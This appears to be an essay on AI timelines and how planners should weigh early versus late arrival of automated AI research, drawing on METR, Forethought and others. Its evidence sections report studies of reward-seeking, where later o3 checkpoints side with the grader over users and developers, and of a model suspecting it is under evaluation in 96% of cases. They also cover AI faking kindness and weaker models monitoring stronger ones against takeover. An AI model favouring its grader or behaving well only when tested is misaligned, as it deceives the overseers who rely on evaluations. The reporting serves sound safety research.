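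The main evidence against a general speed-up comes from Google DeepMind. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company reported in October that its AI progress had not accelerated significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. FutureSearch notes that Google's documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists the company's alert levels for automating and accelerating AI research as "not reached". FutureSearch estimates a 31% or so chance that Google will report reaching one of these levels before the end of 2027. But in late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent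 gains.

Google's October report doesn't refute METR's, because automation arrives when the first company achieves it. Slow progress at one company is stronger evidence about the size of the leader's advantage than about when automation will arrive. But Google's experience shows that AI can write most of a company's code without making that company's models improve faster, so the share of code that AI writes isn't a reliable measure of how close automation is.

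### No agreed scale of difficulty

Alignment difficulty is harder to forecast than the date of a defined event, because it has no natural unit and nobody can measure it for systems that do not exist yet. Two attempts from 2023 to divide it into cases are still useful as history.

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* described three cases. In the optimistic one, methods that already existed are largely sufficient. These include training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from feedback based on a written list of principles. In the intermediate case, catastrophe is a plausible outcome of AI development, but it can be prevented with a great deal of scientific and engineering work. In the pessimistic case, people cannot control systems much more capable than themselves and should not build them.

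Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* grades alignment by the techniques that would be enough to achieve it. At level 1, AI systems are safe by default. Human feedback is enough at level 2, and Constitutional AI at level 3. Beyond that, good behaviour is no longer reliable evidence of good aims, because a model that understands its situation may behave well in training even though it has learned to pursue something else. Developers then need more powerful methods, such as using AI to help supervise AI or inspecting a model's internal workings. At level 10, alignment is impossible.

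Both scales rank cases but don't measure the distance between them. Moving from level 3 to level 4 might take one year of work or thirty, so a planner cannot plug the levels directly into Cotton-Barratt's formula, which measures difficulty in units of work. A planner can still use the levels to ask which methods would fail in each scenario and whether anyone has seen them fail.

### Evidence from today's models

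Anthropic noted in 2023 that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until someone builds very powerful AI, so good behaviour by current models is weak evidence that alignment is easy.

In October, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review shows that a leading developer could not convincingly rule out misalignment with the evidence it had,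 but it does not establish that the models are misaligned or that aligning stronger ones will be hard.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior a grader scores well, so a model meant to learn the task may learn to please the grader instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) examines how this kind of misalignment develops. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided with the grader more often.

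This result is evidence against the idea that models become safe by default as developers train them longer. It is less relevant to whether the standard methods are enough, because the run included no safety training. It also comes from one run of one model. To learn about harder cases, researchers would need to know whether safety training removes the tendency or only hides it, and whether the answer changes as models become more capable.

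These questions are harder to answer when a model suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model could notice every test and still behave the same way when it isn't being tested. But testers learn less from a good result if they cannot rule out that the model behaved well because it suspected a test.

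Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that alignment is easy if a misaligned model could recognise the test. In a hypothetical example, someone starts with even odds that alignment is easy or hard, and expects a model to pass a set of tests 95% of the time if it is easy. If a model would pass only 30% of the time when alignment is hard, a pass should raise the probability that alignment is easy from 50% to 76%. If that model can usually recognise the tests and passes 80% of the time, a pass should raise the probability only to 54%.

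The 2026 evidence gives some reason to lower the probability of Anthropic's optimistic case. It is much less useful for telling the intermediate case from the pessimistic one, because the difference between them depends on how well safety methods work on systems more capable than the people supervising them. Researchers have not been able to test this, so planners will have to rely mostly on theoretical arguments to divide probability between the two cases.

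### Why a median date is not enough

People often summarize their timelines with a median, the year by which they think AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Two planners with the same median can still have good reason to work on different things. Both planners in the next table give even odds to full automation of AI research by the end of 2032. They also agree on leverage, which is how much an extra unit of effort achieves in each period. The leverage values are invented.

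| Automation arrives | Leverage | Planner A: probability | A: impact weight | Planner B: probability | B: impact weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | 4 | 5% | 0.20 | 30% | 1.20 |
| 2029–2032 | 2 | 45% | 0.90 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 2033–2040 | 1 | 45% | 0.45 | 20% | 0.20 |
| After 2040 | 1 | 5% | 0.05 | 30% | 0.30 |

Planner A should look first for projects suited to 2029–2032, while Planner B should look for projects that produce results by the end of 2028. Advice based only on B's median would have been wrong for B.

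Real forecasts make this worse because they are lopsided. If the median is 2030, AI can arrive only a little earlier, but it can arrive decades later. Ord calculated that Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026 implied a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have ignored 65% of the probability.

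Medians also move a lot. In the spring, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, they made their largest revision of the year.

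Their checks against the *AI 2027* scenario changed almost as quickly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Cotra made a narrower forecast in January, predicting that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. The best measured figure was about five hours at the time and about 12 by March, though the March figure had a very wide margin of error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she called her forecasts much too conservative.

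Someone who planned around the latest median would have had to change plans several times this year. With a full distribution, new evidence shifts some probability from one period to another, and the impact weights change in proportion. The distribution has to allow for the forecaster's model being wrong, which the AI Futures Project's estimate of under 4% for a 1.7-fold speed-up did not. Someone who gave that model an 80% chance of being sound, and the speed-up a 30% chance if it was not, would have put the speed-up at about 9% overall and been less surprised by what happened in November.

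A distribution over dates leaves out alignment difficulty, and the two may be related. A planner might give a 40% chance to early AI and a 50% chance to alignment being hard. If the two are independent, there is a 20% chance that AI comes early and alignment is hard, and a 20% chance that AI comes early and alignment is easy. But if the planner agrees with Christiano that the danger is greater when AI comes soon, and thinks this is because alignment is 70% likely to be hard in that case, the chances become 28% and 12%.

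## Why extra work may count for more or less if AI comes soon

Greenblatt gave only about a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated by September 2028, but he argued in the same reply to Ord that most people working on AI risk should focus on short timelines. He argued this partly because 25% is a lot, and partly because he thinks an extra unit of work achieves more if AI comes soon.

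Delaney leans the same way, but less strongly. After listing considerations on both sides, he suggests focusing on "30th percentile timelines", the date by which a person thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. That date is roughly spring 2029 on Greenblatt's figures and about 2033 on Ord's. In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post mainly for people who run student outreach, one contributor also judged the case for focusing on short timelines moderately stronger, though some draft readers disagreed.

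All three reached their views by weighing considerations, some of which overlap, so a planner who adds them up can easily count the same fact twice under different names.

### Fewer people and less time

The faster the field grows, the more neglectedness favours early scenarios in Cotton-Barratt's formula. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time workers at AI safety organisations, up from about 400 in 2022. It estimated that technical staff had grown by 21% a year since 2010, and staff in policy, advocacy and similar work by about 30%. If the field's accumulated work grows by 25% a year, it will be about six times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. An extra year of work would therefore add about six times as much to the chance of success if AI arrives at the end of 2027 rather than the end of 2035.

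People have suggested much larger factors. One forum commenter thought the field might put in almost 1,000 times as much effort if AI took twenty years as if it took five. That would require effort to grow about 58% a year over the extra fifteen years. Growth of 25% a year would give a factor of 28. The same commenter's overall guess was more modest. They guessed that each decade of delay makes work aimed at that date about a tenth as valuable, after allowing for the problem becoming somewhat more tractable. Another reader guessed a third to a fifth as valuable.

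McAleese's count is rough. He found organisations with Google searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff from their websites. A researcher at one university centre replied that the centre had about 18 technical safety workers, where McAleese had listed 10, and that he had missed many academics and Chinese groups. Someone at another centre thought that only about a quarter of its 25 listed staff belonged in the count. Missing the same share of people every year would not change the growth rate, but new organisations may be easier to find than old ones, which would make growth look too fast. The field is also unlikely to grow by 25% a year indefinitely, since twenty years at that rate would turn 1,100 people into about 95,000.

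Scenarios in which AI arrives very late might also be neglected. In the 2020 discussion that Kokotajlo started, one answer described a world in which AI progress stalls, people lose interest and safety researchers look like failed prophets. Ord has a similar worry about 2035. Early scenarios may therefore have less of an advantage over very late ones than over those in between.

Neglectedness matters most for work that counts once, such as a safety technique or policy advice, and less for recruiting, as in Cotton-Barratt's growth model. Delaney also thinks the few people who take an imminent explosion in AI capabilities seriously have unusual influence because most people do not. They could lose that influence quickly if the danger became obvious to everyone.

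### Knowing where to aim

Planners know far more about a world where AI arrives in 2028 than one where it arrives in 2035. For 2028, they can guess who will be in government and which companies will build the AI. By 2035, as Ord imagines in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, China may have built its own chip industry or invaded Taiwan, and unemployment caused by AI may have transformed public opinion. Greenblatt and Delaney both count the greater predictability of the near term in favour of work aimed at short timelines.

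Ord described the same problem in his 2014 paper for the Global Priorities Project and called it nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may later learn that another risk mattered more, that regulation was a better approach, or that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done far in advance was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

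He was writing when surveys put human-level AI about 25 to 35 years away, so a planner should not apply his estimate of a tenth to AI arriving in 2035. If research loses the same share of its value each year and falls to a tenth after thirty years, it loses about half after nine. The loss could be greater if AI methods now change faster than they did in 2014.

Predictability and nearsightedness both describe the difficulty of foreseeing distant problems, so a planner should count it only once. This difficulty is a reason to postpone specific research on a distant problem, but not to ignore the distant scenario. If AI arrives in 2045, people can do much of that research in 2040. In the meantime they can acquire money, skills or political influence, which remain useful when the problem changes. tlevin makes a similar point about a master's degree. It contributes little if AI comes before 2029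 but is fairly useful if AI comes later, whereas people researching a distant scenario also have to guess what it will look like.

Ord allowed exceptions for early research. It can show which risks are credible, persuade academics to take a field seriously, or give a young movement something concrete to do.

It helps to know which companies matter, and also to know people who work there. Forethought notes that many people in the AI safety field work at the leading companies or collaborate with them, so a new safety method has a good chance of being used. The companies also listen to the field's niche concerns, such as whether AI systems could be sentient. Taylor and MacAskill expect this access to weaken if governments take over AI projects or China takes the lead.

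Only people with access have this leverage. The 2023 contributor described a case in which a company builds transformative AI within a year and expects careless rivals to release dangerous models weeks later. Senior people in companies and governments, and their advisers, might be able to do something about it, but almost nobody else could. In Washington, access may even be a reason to focus on later dates. Delaney points out that people who expect the Trump administration to ignore advice on AI safety might do better to plan for a different administration.

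Greenblatt also mentions a psychological advantage. He expects people to think more concretely, and with less bias, about events that are close. He gives no evidence for this, and the effect could be the opposite if a close deadline makes people panic.

### More danger, so more to reduce

Greenblatt also thinks that short timelines are riskier and that most kinds of work have more leverage in riskier worlds. He said this depends on his views about the level of risk and which interventions are best.

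Forethought agrees that an early arrival is probably more dangerous, partly because takeoff would probably be faster. Many plans for preventing an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to train, monitor or restrain stronger ones. If capabilities jump quickly, the trusted models fall too far behind to do this well.

Taylor and MacAskill's best argument on the other side is that today's kind of AI may be unusually safe. Developers first train language models on human writing, so the models understand human values before anyone trains them to act on those values. A system trained from scratch to win a strategy game would not begin with that understanding. AI will probably be built with current methods if it comes soon, but it may not be if it comes late.

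Some of the extra danger in early scenarios is neglectedness under another name, because risk is higher partly when less safety work has been done. The earlier example, in which solving alignment could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, shows how the double counting happens:

| | AI comes soon | AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Total work by then, in researcher-years | 100 | 10,000 |
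| Chance of success | 25% | 75% |
| Added by one more researcher-year | 0.11 points | 0.0011 points |

Extra work is 100 times as valuable in the early scenario. This figure already accounts for the higher risk of failure there (75% against 25%), because the formula uses the total amount of work to calculate both the chance of failure and the value of an extra year. Multiplying by three because failure is three times as likely would count the risk twice and wrongly give 300.

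Danger should get separate weight when a project removes a fixed share of the remaining risk. A monitoring system that stops one in a hundred takeovers cuts risk by 0.4 percentage points where takeover risk is 40% and by 0.05 points where it is 5%. The same applies when the danger has other causes, such as a faster takeoff, as long as they don't also make the monitoring system fail.

### Resources that grow

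On longer timelines, people who want to reduce AI risk will have more money, more colleagues and more experience. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, from which much of the AI safety field comes, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, its resources would multiply by 2.1 to 6 between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035.

The footnotes to Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* show where the range comes from. Todd estimated that the number of people in the community grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020. Committed funding rose from $10 billion in 2015 to $46 billion in 2021, but $16.5 billion of this came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed the following year. Taylor and MacAskill put funding growth without FTX at 24% a year, though over six full years it is about 20%. These figures are at least five years old,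 and FTX's collapse shows that resources can disappear suddenly. A community can also gradually fail or drift away from its values. Taylor and MacAskill think planners can account for such risks by using a lower growth rate.

Growth gives each group more resources in 2035, but it also means that more people will be working on the problem, so each unit of work adds less. Under logarithmic returns, the value of a group's work depends on its share of all the relevant work. If the group and the rest of the field both grow by 15% a year, that share stays the same, and growth favours neither 2035 nor the earlier date.

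The date AI arrives matters if a donor's fund and the total amount of safety work grow at different rates. Suppose the fund grows by 15% a year and the total by 30%. After eight years the fund can buy three times as much, but the total is eight times as large, so spending the fund adds about 38% as much to the chance of success as spending it at the start would have. Counting only the fund's growth would make the late scenario look three times better, while counting only neglectedness would make the early one look eight times better. Forethought expects governments and other institutions to spend more on takeover risk if they have longer to notice it, which is a reason to think the community's share of the total will fall.

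The argument from growth is stronger for people who can cause it. In a 2014 paper, Ord guessed that an hour of early movement building could very well produce a hundred hours of work later, and that work on growth or on choosing a better direction could be ten times as valuable as ordinary work. At 25% growth, one hour takes about 21 years to become a hundred. By 2035 it would become only about seven, or between two and three at 10% growth. Good recruiters may do much better than these averages, since most members of a movement spend little time recruiting. Giving What We Can, which Ord and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage donations to effective charities, now has more than 10,000 members. But Ord also warned that a movement that grows too quickly may change its core values or collapse.

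Many people in AI safety are in their twenties or early in their careers, and Delaney expects them to be more senior and influential if AI comes late. Ord used the term self-improvement for investments such as getting a degree or improving how an organisation runs. These bring benefits for longer if they are made earlier.

The 2023 contributor used the field's inexperience to argue for both sides. Because so many people are junior, little high-quality work will get done if AI comes soon, which makes good work more valuable in that case. But each junior person will be able to do more if AI comes late. Both can be true, since each unit of good work can become less valuable while each person produces more units. If everyone gains skill at the same rate, the effects cancel, as they do for money. The argument from seniority is strongest for someone who expects to gain influence faster than the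 rest of the field. For someone already at the peak of their career, it favors focusing on the case where AI comes soon.

Young people may also give up on early scenarios too easily. One forum participant described many conversations with aspiring researchers who justified doing a PhD by saying they would have no effect if AI came soon. The participant thought the researchers were overlooking jobs outside research, such as governance and outreach.

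### Understanding that grows

Forethought expects that if AI arrives late, the world will benefit from eight to eighteen more years of progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions. People have analysed some threats, such as the use of AI to stage a coup, in depth only in the last few years, so in another decade they could find much better ways to prevent them.

In the 2020 discussion, one contributor argued that something was "fishy" about this consideration. If AI is close, people already know a good deal about what it will be like, whereas if it is far away, they will need years of learning to reach the same point. The contributor thought these effects roughly cancelled but was not sure.

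They probably do cancel for knowledge about particular AI systems, which people gain as those systems approach, but they don't for more general knowledge. Better theories of how to share power or make collective decisions would be useful with any kind of AI, and the world will have more of them in 2045 than in 2027. The extra time therefore helps most with broad strategic questions, such as what society should do once it has avoided a takeover. Greenblatt said he was most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the effort should go to improving the future in this way and that such work has more leverage if AI comes late. He did not accept either claim, but he was very uncertain.

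Ord used the term "course setting" for work that finds out whether a field is heading in the wrong direction, and he considered his own paper an example. Such work is most valuable when it is done early and the timeline is long. Discovering that half the field is working on the wrong problem could save twenty years of that half's work if AI takes twenty years to arrive, but at most two years if it arrives in two.

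### Work that has to happen in order

Some work has to be done in stages, one after another, so it takes a long time however many people do it. Ord's 2014 paper calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. A field with many stages ahead needs to start early, because hiring ten times as many people at the end will not get it through them ten times as fast. Ord was less sure of this than of his other considerations. The examples he knew from business suggested delays of a couple of years at most.

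The toy model in *A note about differential technological development* has much greater serial depth. It assumes that alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people are available. If AI is 20 years away, the research cannot finish in time and another researcher makes no difference. If AI is 26 years away, the research can finish only if all four long pieces start within a year. If AI is 50 years away, they can wait. So an early start decides the outcome only if AI arrives in a fairly narrow range of years.

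The numbers in this example are invented, but shorter sequences have the same effect. Research that needs five years of sequential work is useless if AI arrives in 2028, but it could be finished by 2035. According to another forum post, one reason to expect long sequences in alignment is that talented newcomers usually pursue their own directions. Four such people may therefore start four research programmes without finishing any of them sooner.

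Using AI systems as researchers might not overcome the limits on parallel work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes how, after AI automates research, technological progress might explode, explode more slowly or not explode at all, depending on how tight those limits are. However, AI systems might improve their research judgement much faster than humans can, which would make each step quicker. Tight limits would also slow research on making AI more powerful, which would leave more time for safety.

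Political work can also require a sequence of steps, and Delaney suggests that some international agreements may need many. The 2023 contributor gave the example of plans to control AI through the supply of computing power. Some of these plans would take a long time to put in place, and they work best if advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, which would tend to delay its arrival. The contributor also warned that competition between developers could close off options well before the milestone, so the time available to complete any sequence of steps may be shorter than the timeline.

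Long projects are often still worthwhile under a broad forecast. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a substantial effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI will arrive before then at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. With Greenblatt's forecast for automated AI research, it would keep about half. Ord adds that direct safety work may be more valuable now because fewer people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of finishing too late. Even so, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain the best about half the time after they account for AI timelines.

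### Does the work carry over?

Greenblatt expects work aimed at short timelines to be useful on longer ones too, but thinks work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI comes soon. The 2023 contributor tentatively agreed. Research on understanding models' internal workings, US regulation and governance inside AI companies could help whether AI comes soon or later. Outreach to students and acquiring citizenship of an influential country would do little if AI came within two years.

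A planner can favour work designed for early AI even when AI is more likely to come late, provided that work keeps enough of its value in the late scenario. Suppose one project is designed for early AI and another for late AI, and the two are equally valuable in their intended scenarios. The late project keeps 20% of its value if AI comes early. If the early project also keeps 20% of its value when AI comes late, it is the better choice only when the chance of early AI is above 50%. If it keeps 80%, it is the better choice whenever that chance is above 20%.

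Work that assumes AI will come soon can also do harm if it comes late. One reader replied to Greenblatt that Anthropic and others had used the possibility of imminent AI to justify getting to the front of the field, and had then pushed the field forward. Another reader thought this was irrelevant because the companies exist to build such AI, whatever justifications are available to them. A further reply pointed out that the justifications can still affect people who are deciding whether to join or fund those companies.

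Ord identifies less dramatic risks. People who expect AI very soon may compromise their values to win over the people who now run companies and governments. They may also make alarming claims that discredit them if nothing happens for a decade. These risks are small for a technical paper on monitoring AI and much larger for a public campaign built around AI arriving in 2027, so whether short-timeline work stays useful if AI comes later depends a great deal on the kind of work.

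### Language-model research and a different kind of AI

The transfer claim is harder to support if AI capable of taking over arrives late and the first such system is not a language model. One researcher who was planning to work on language-model alignment examined this case to check that the work would still be valuable. The researcher assumed that the new systems would be at least as powerful as current ones but not wildly superhuman, and that developers could train them to do specific things.

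Under those assumptions, a surprising amount of existing work would carry over. Tests that look only at an AI's behaviour would work unchanged. Researchers could repeat many experiments on the new systems, for example by training one to cheat and seeing whether it then misbehaves elsewhere. Some methods for inspecting a model's internals might also work, since any general AI probably uses only a small part of its knowledge for a given task, which makes it easier to see which parts are active. A commenter added that much research on keeping untrusted AI under control assumes only that the AI is a program running on a computer. But researchers couldn't read a new AI's reasoning if it didn't write any down.

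Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that even the methods that carry over might not help. He expects future AI to learn much as human brains do. In his view, language models behave decently because they pick up decent habits, along with most of their abilities, by imitating human writing. Later training mainly selects among behaviours the model has already learned. A brain-like AI would get its aims from a reward function, code that scores what it does, rather than from this kind of imitation, and nobody knows how to write a reward function that makes an AI care about people. Rewarding such an AI for acting kindly might therefore teach it to fake kindness.

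If Byrnes is right, researchers could run today's tests on the new system and learn little from the results. The optimistic researcher accepted that a personality test which reliably detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about a different kind of AI. So the tools are more likely to carry over than the findings, and methods that assume an AI is untrustworthy are more likely to carry over than those that try to make it good.

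Language-model research could also help indirectly, because language models may help to build and monitor the systems that replace them, and trustworthy models would make that work safer. This would require researchers to make language models trustworthy before they are replaced. The same models would also help developers build the dangerous systems sooner. Byrnes doubts that using AI to supervise AI would help much with brain-like systems.

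In the two-project example, suppose the early project is language-model research, which keeps 80% of its value if late AI is still a language model and 20% if it is something else. If these outcomes are equally likely, the research keeps half its value on average and is the better choice when the chance of early AI is above about 38%. If late AI were certain to be a language model, the threshold would be 20%.

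Byrnes's view also weakens two arguments for prioritizing short timelines. Late AI would be more dangerous than early AI if it lacked the habits that language models pick up from human writing. And a large safety field in 2035 might have done little work on the right problem. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists only Byrnes, out of about 600 technical workers, under the safety of brain-like AI.

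## How much is saved when takeover is prevented

Neglectedness, danger and growth all affect how much an extra unit of work reduces takeover risk. Leverage also depends on how good the future would be if takeover were prevented. If humanity avoids an AI takeover but a small group then uses AI to seize power permanently, preventing the takeover will have achieved much less than if the future had gone well. In a January 2026 Forethought note, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill argued that planners had neglected this factor, and they estimated it for AI research that becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

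### Two ways to improve the future

The year before, MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, had distinguished "surviving", which means avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction, from "flourishing", which means improving the future that follows. He argued that surviving isn't enough because the future could still fall far short of what is possible. The Forethought note has a matching pair of quantities:

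takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in the value of the future without a takeover × chance of avoiding a takeover

Value runs from 0, for the future after an AI takeover, to 1, for the best achievable future. A simplifying assumption is that nobody can change how good the future after a takeover would be.

Some projects have both takeover impact and trajectory impact. If a project raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 80% to 82%, and the value of a future without takeover from 0.20 to 0.21, its takeover impact is 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004. Its trajectory impact is 0.82 × 0.01 = 0.0082, because the improvement only matters in the 82% of cases without a takeover. The two add up to 0.0122, the full gain in expected value.

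In both formulas, the second term depends largely on people outside the project. They have to avoid wars and coups if the project prevents a takeover, or avoid a takeover if the project prevents a coup.

### What has to go right after survival

To put a number on the future without a takeover, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible. The value of a scenario is then roughly the probability of reaching such a future. They think this is very unlikely unless the world meets four conditions over the next century:

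- Power does not become extremely concentrated, with fewer than 20 people controlling almost all the world's resources.
- No other catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic, kills everyone or does lasting damage to civilisation.
- Enough people with good-enough values have influence. Such values need not be right to begin with, but they would lead to the right ones after careful reflection.
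- People do reflect well, and those who still disagree manage to strike bargains. They could fail by fixing their values too early, by suppressing important ideas or by threatening one another.

Each probability in the table assumes that there is no takeover and that the conditions above it are met, so the four can be multiplied together. T stands for Taylor and M for MacAskill.

| | T: 2027 | T: 2035 | T: 2045 | M: 2027 | M: 2035 | M: 2045 |
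|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Good reflection and bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

The last row is a recalculation. Forethought prints 0.14 for Taylor's 2045 product, but her four factors multiply to about 0.157. On her figures, a future saved in 2035 is therefore worth about 1.75 times as much as one saved in 2045, not 1.93 times. MacAskill's 2045 product is also slightly off, and his ratio should be 1.62 instead of 1.58. With these corrections, 2035 still ranks first for both.

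Even if the world met all four conditions, it might not reach a near-best future. The authors set the probability that it would to 1 throughout, because they had no strong view on how it varies with the date. The products therefore overestimate value, but they still allow comparisons between dates if the true probability is about the same for each.

Taylor thinks a surviving future is four or five times as valuable as MacAskill does, mainly because MacAskill thinks good-enough values are much rarer. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that only people who already lean towards utilitarianism, the view that one should do the most good for everyone, would have such values. This can affect the choice between dates because it does not lower his figures by the same proportion at each one. He thinks these people are most likely to have influence in 2035, and his figure for good-enough values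 rises by 22% from 2027 to 2035, compared with 14% for Taylor's.

### Why the middle date comes out ahead

Forethought expects a faster takeoff if AI comes soon. AI can speed up its own improvement by writing better software, designing better chips or building more chip factories, and the faster of these feedback loops will probably be automated first. Also, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly once it does, which gives institutions more time to respond.

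A fast takeoff makes it easier for one company or government to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that nobody else could resist it. Taylor bases her estimate of the risk of extreme power concentration on this possibility. If AI comes by 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining such an advantage, and a 22% risk of a coup there if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining one, with about even odds that extreme concentration would follow. The total risk of extreme concentration is then about 24%.

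She estimates that by 2035 slower takeoff and better preparation cut the risk of a coup to 10% if the United States is dominant, but China's chance of dominance rises to 30%, so the total risk falls only to about 20%. By 2045 she puts China's chance at 50%, and almost all the risk comes from Chinese dominance. MacAskill also gives about even odds of extreme concentration of power if China wins, compared with 10–20% if the United States wins. He thinks the chance that the United States reaches advanced AI first falls from 95% in 2027 to 80% in 2035 and 50% in 2045.

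Other catastrophes become slightly more likely the longer AI takes to develop, even though a slow takeoff should help institutions prevent them. Taylor and MacAskill think the years just before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, because AI could make it easier to engineer a pandemic before it makes it easier to stop one. The risk builds up with each of these years. More time also lets governments and companies get used to AI tools, which Taylor and MacAskill weakly expect to do more good than harm, despite the likely growth in misinformation.

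Both authors worry that good-enough values could be missing if power is highly but not extremely concentrated by their definition, with perhaps 100 people in charge instead of 20. A smaller group is less likely to include anyone with such values. Taylor thinks this concentration is somewhat more likely at both ends of the range, because takeoff is fast in 2027 and China is stronger in 2045. She also thinks a hasty choice of values is particularly likely if AI comes soon.

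A selection effect partly explains the reflection figures. A society that got through a very fast takeoff without a coup, a takeover or a catastrophe must have been competent or lucky. Taylor therefore raises her estimate of society's competence more for 2027 than for later dates, when the challenges it had already survived were probably easier. This favours 2027, but she still ranks 2035 higher because she thinks an open society is more likely then. MacAskill mentions the opposing argument that if AI becomes extremely good at spreading false but persuasive ideas, state control over information might protect people's judgement, which would make a Chinese lead less bad.

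Forethought says a future saved in 2027 is worth less than one saved in 2035 mainly because of the concentration of power. But in the table, the row for concentration of power adds only 5% to Taylor's figure for 2035 and 8% to MacAskill's, while the rows for values and reflection together add about 25% and 47%. The explanation fits these numbers better if it also covers the less extreme concentration of power that Forethought counted under values.

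### How much extra risk reduction 2027 needs

By Forethought's rounded figures, work aimed at 2027 has to cut takeover risk by 29% more than work aimed at 2035 to have the same takeover impact on Taylor's estimate, or 54% more on MacAskill's. The unrounded products give 31% and 56%. For example, cutting the risk by about 1.3 percentage points (Taylor) or 1.6 points (MacAskill) in 2027 would do as much good as cutting it by one point in 2035.

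The rule compares leverage, so a planner still has to weight each scenario by its probability. If the planner thinks automation around 2035 is twice as likely as automation by the end of 2027, the required cuts double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

Neglectedness alone could be enough to meet even the higher of these thresholds, because with the safety field's work growing 25% a year, an extra year of work is about six times as useful in 2027 as in 2035. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately meet the condition, and suggest that they focus on short timelines.

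They are less convinced that funders meet it. In the earlier example, a donor's fund grew by 15% a year and total safety work by 30%, which made the fund about 2.7 times as useful if AI came at the start of an eight-year period as at the end. This assumes the donor could spend equally well at either date. If rushing to hire people and start projects wasted half the fund's value, the advantage would fall to a factor of about 1.3, level with Taylor's threshold and below MacAskill's. The advice that funders should aim closer to 2035 therefore depends heavily on how much value hurried spending would waste.

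### Will the United States lose its lead?

When the note appeared on LessWrong, a reader objected that it barely explained why the United States would lose its lead if AI comes later. Forethought does suggest that China may learn to make advanced chips at home and that its AI companies may overtake Western rivals. It adds that a later takeoff is more likely to depend on building chip factories quickly, and that China may be better at expanding industrial production. But the note cites little evidence for these claims, and both authors' 2045 figures depend on them.

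The recent evidence mostly concerns the next five years and favours the United States over that period. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes fewer and weaker chips than the American company Nvidia. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei's total output of computing power will be roughly 25 times smaller than Nvidia's, and think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 while export controls hold it back. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, speakers at a summit hosted by Tsinghua University in Beijing put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking American leaders within three to five years below 20%, with computing power as the main obstacle.

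Forecasters who expect America to win in the near term are much less confident about later dates. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* concedes that China will be in a strong position if AI doesn't start improving itself rapidly until the 2030s, partly because China has far more energy available. This supports the direction of Taylor and MacAskill's estimates, but not their size. An even chance of a Chinese lead in 2045 may reflect little more than nobody being able to predict the leader two decades ahead.

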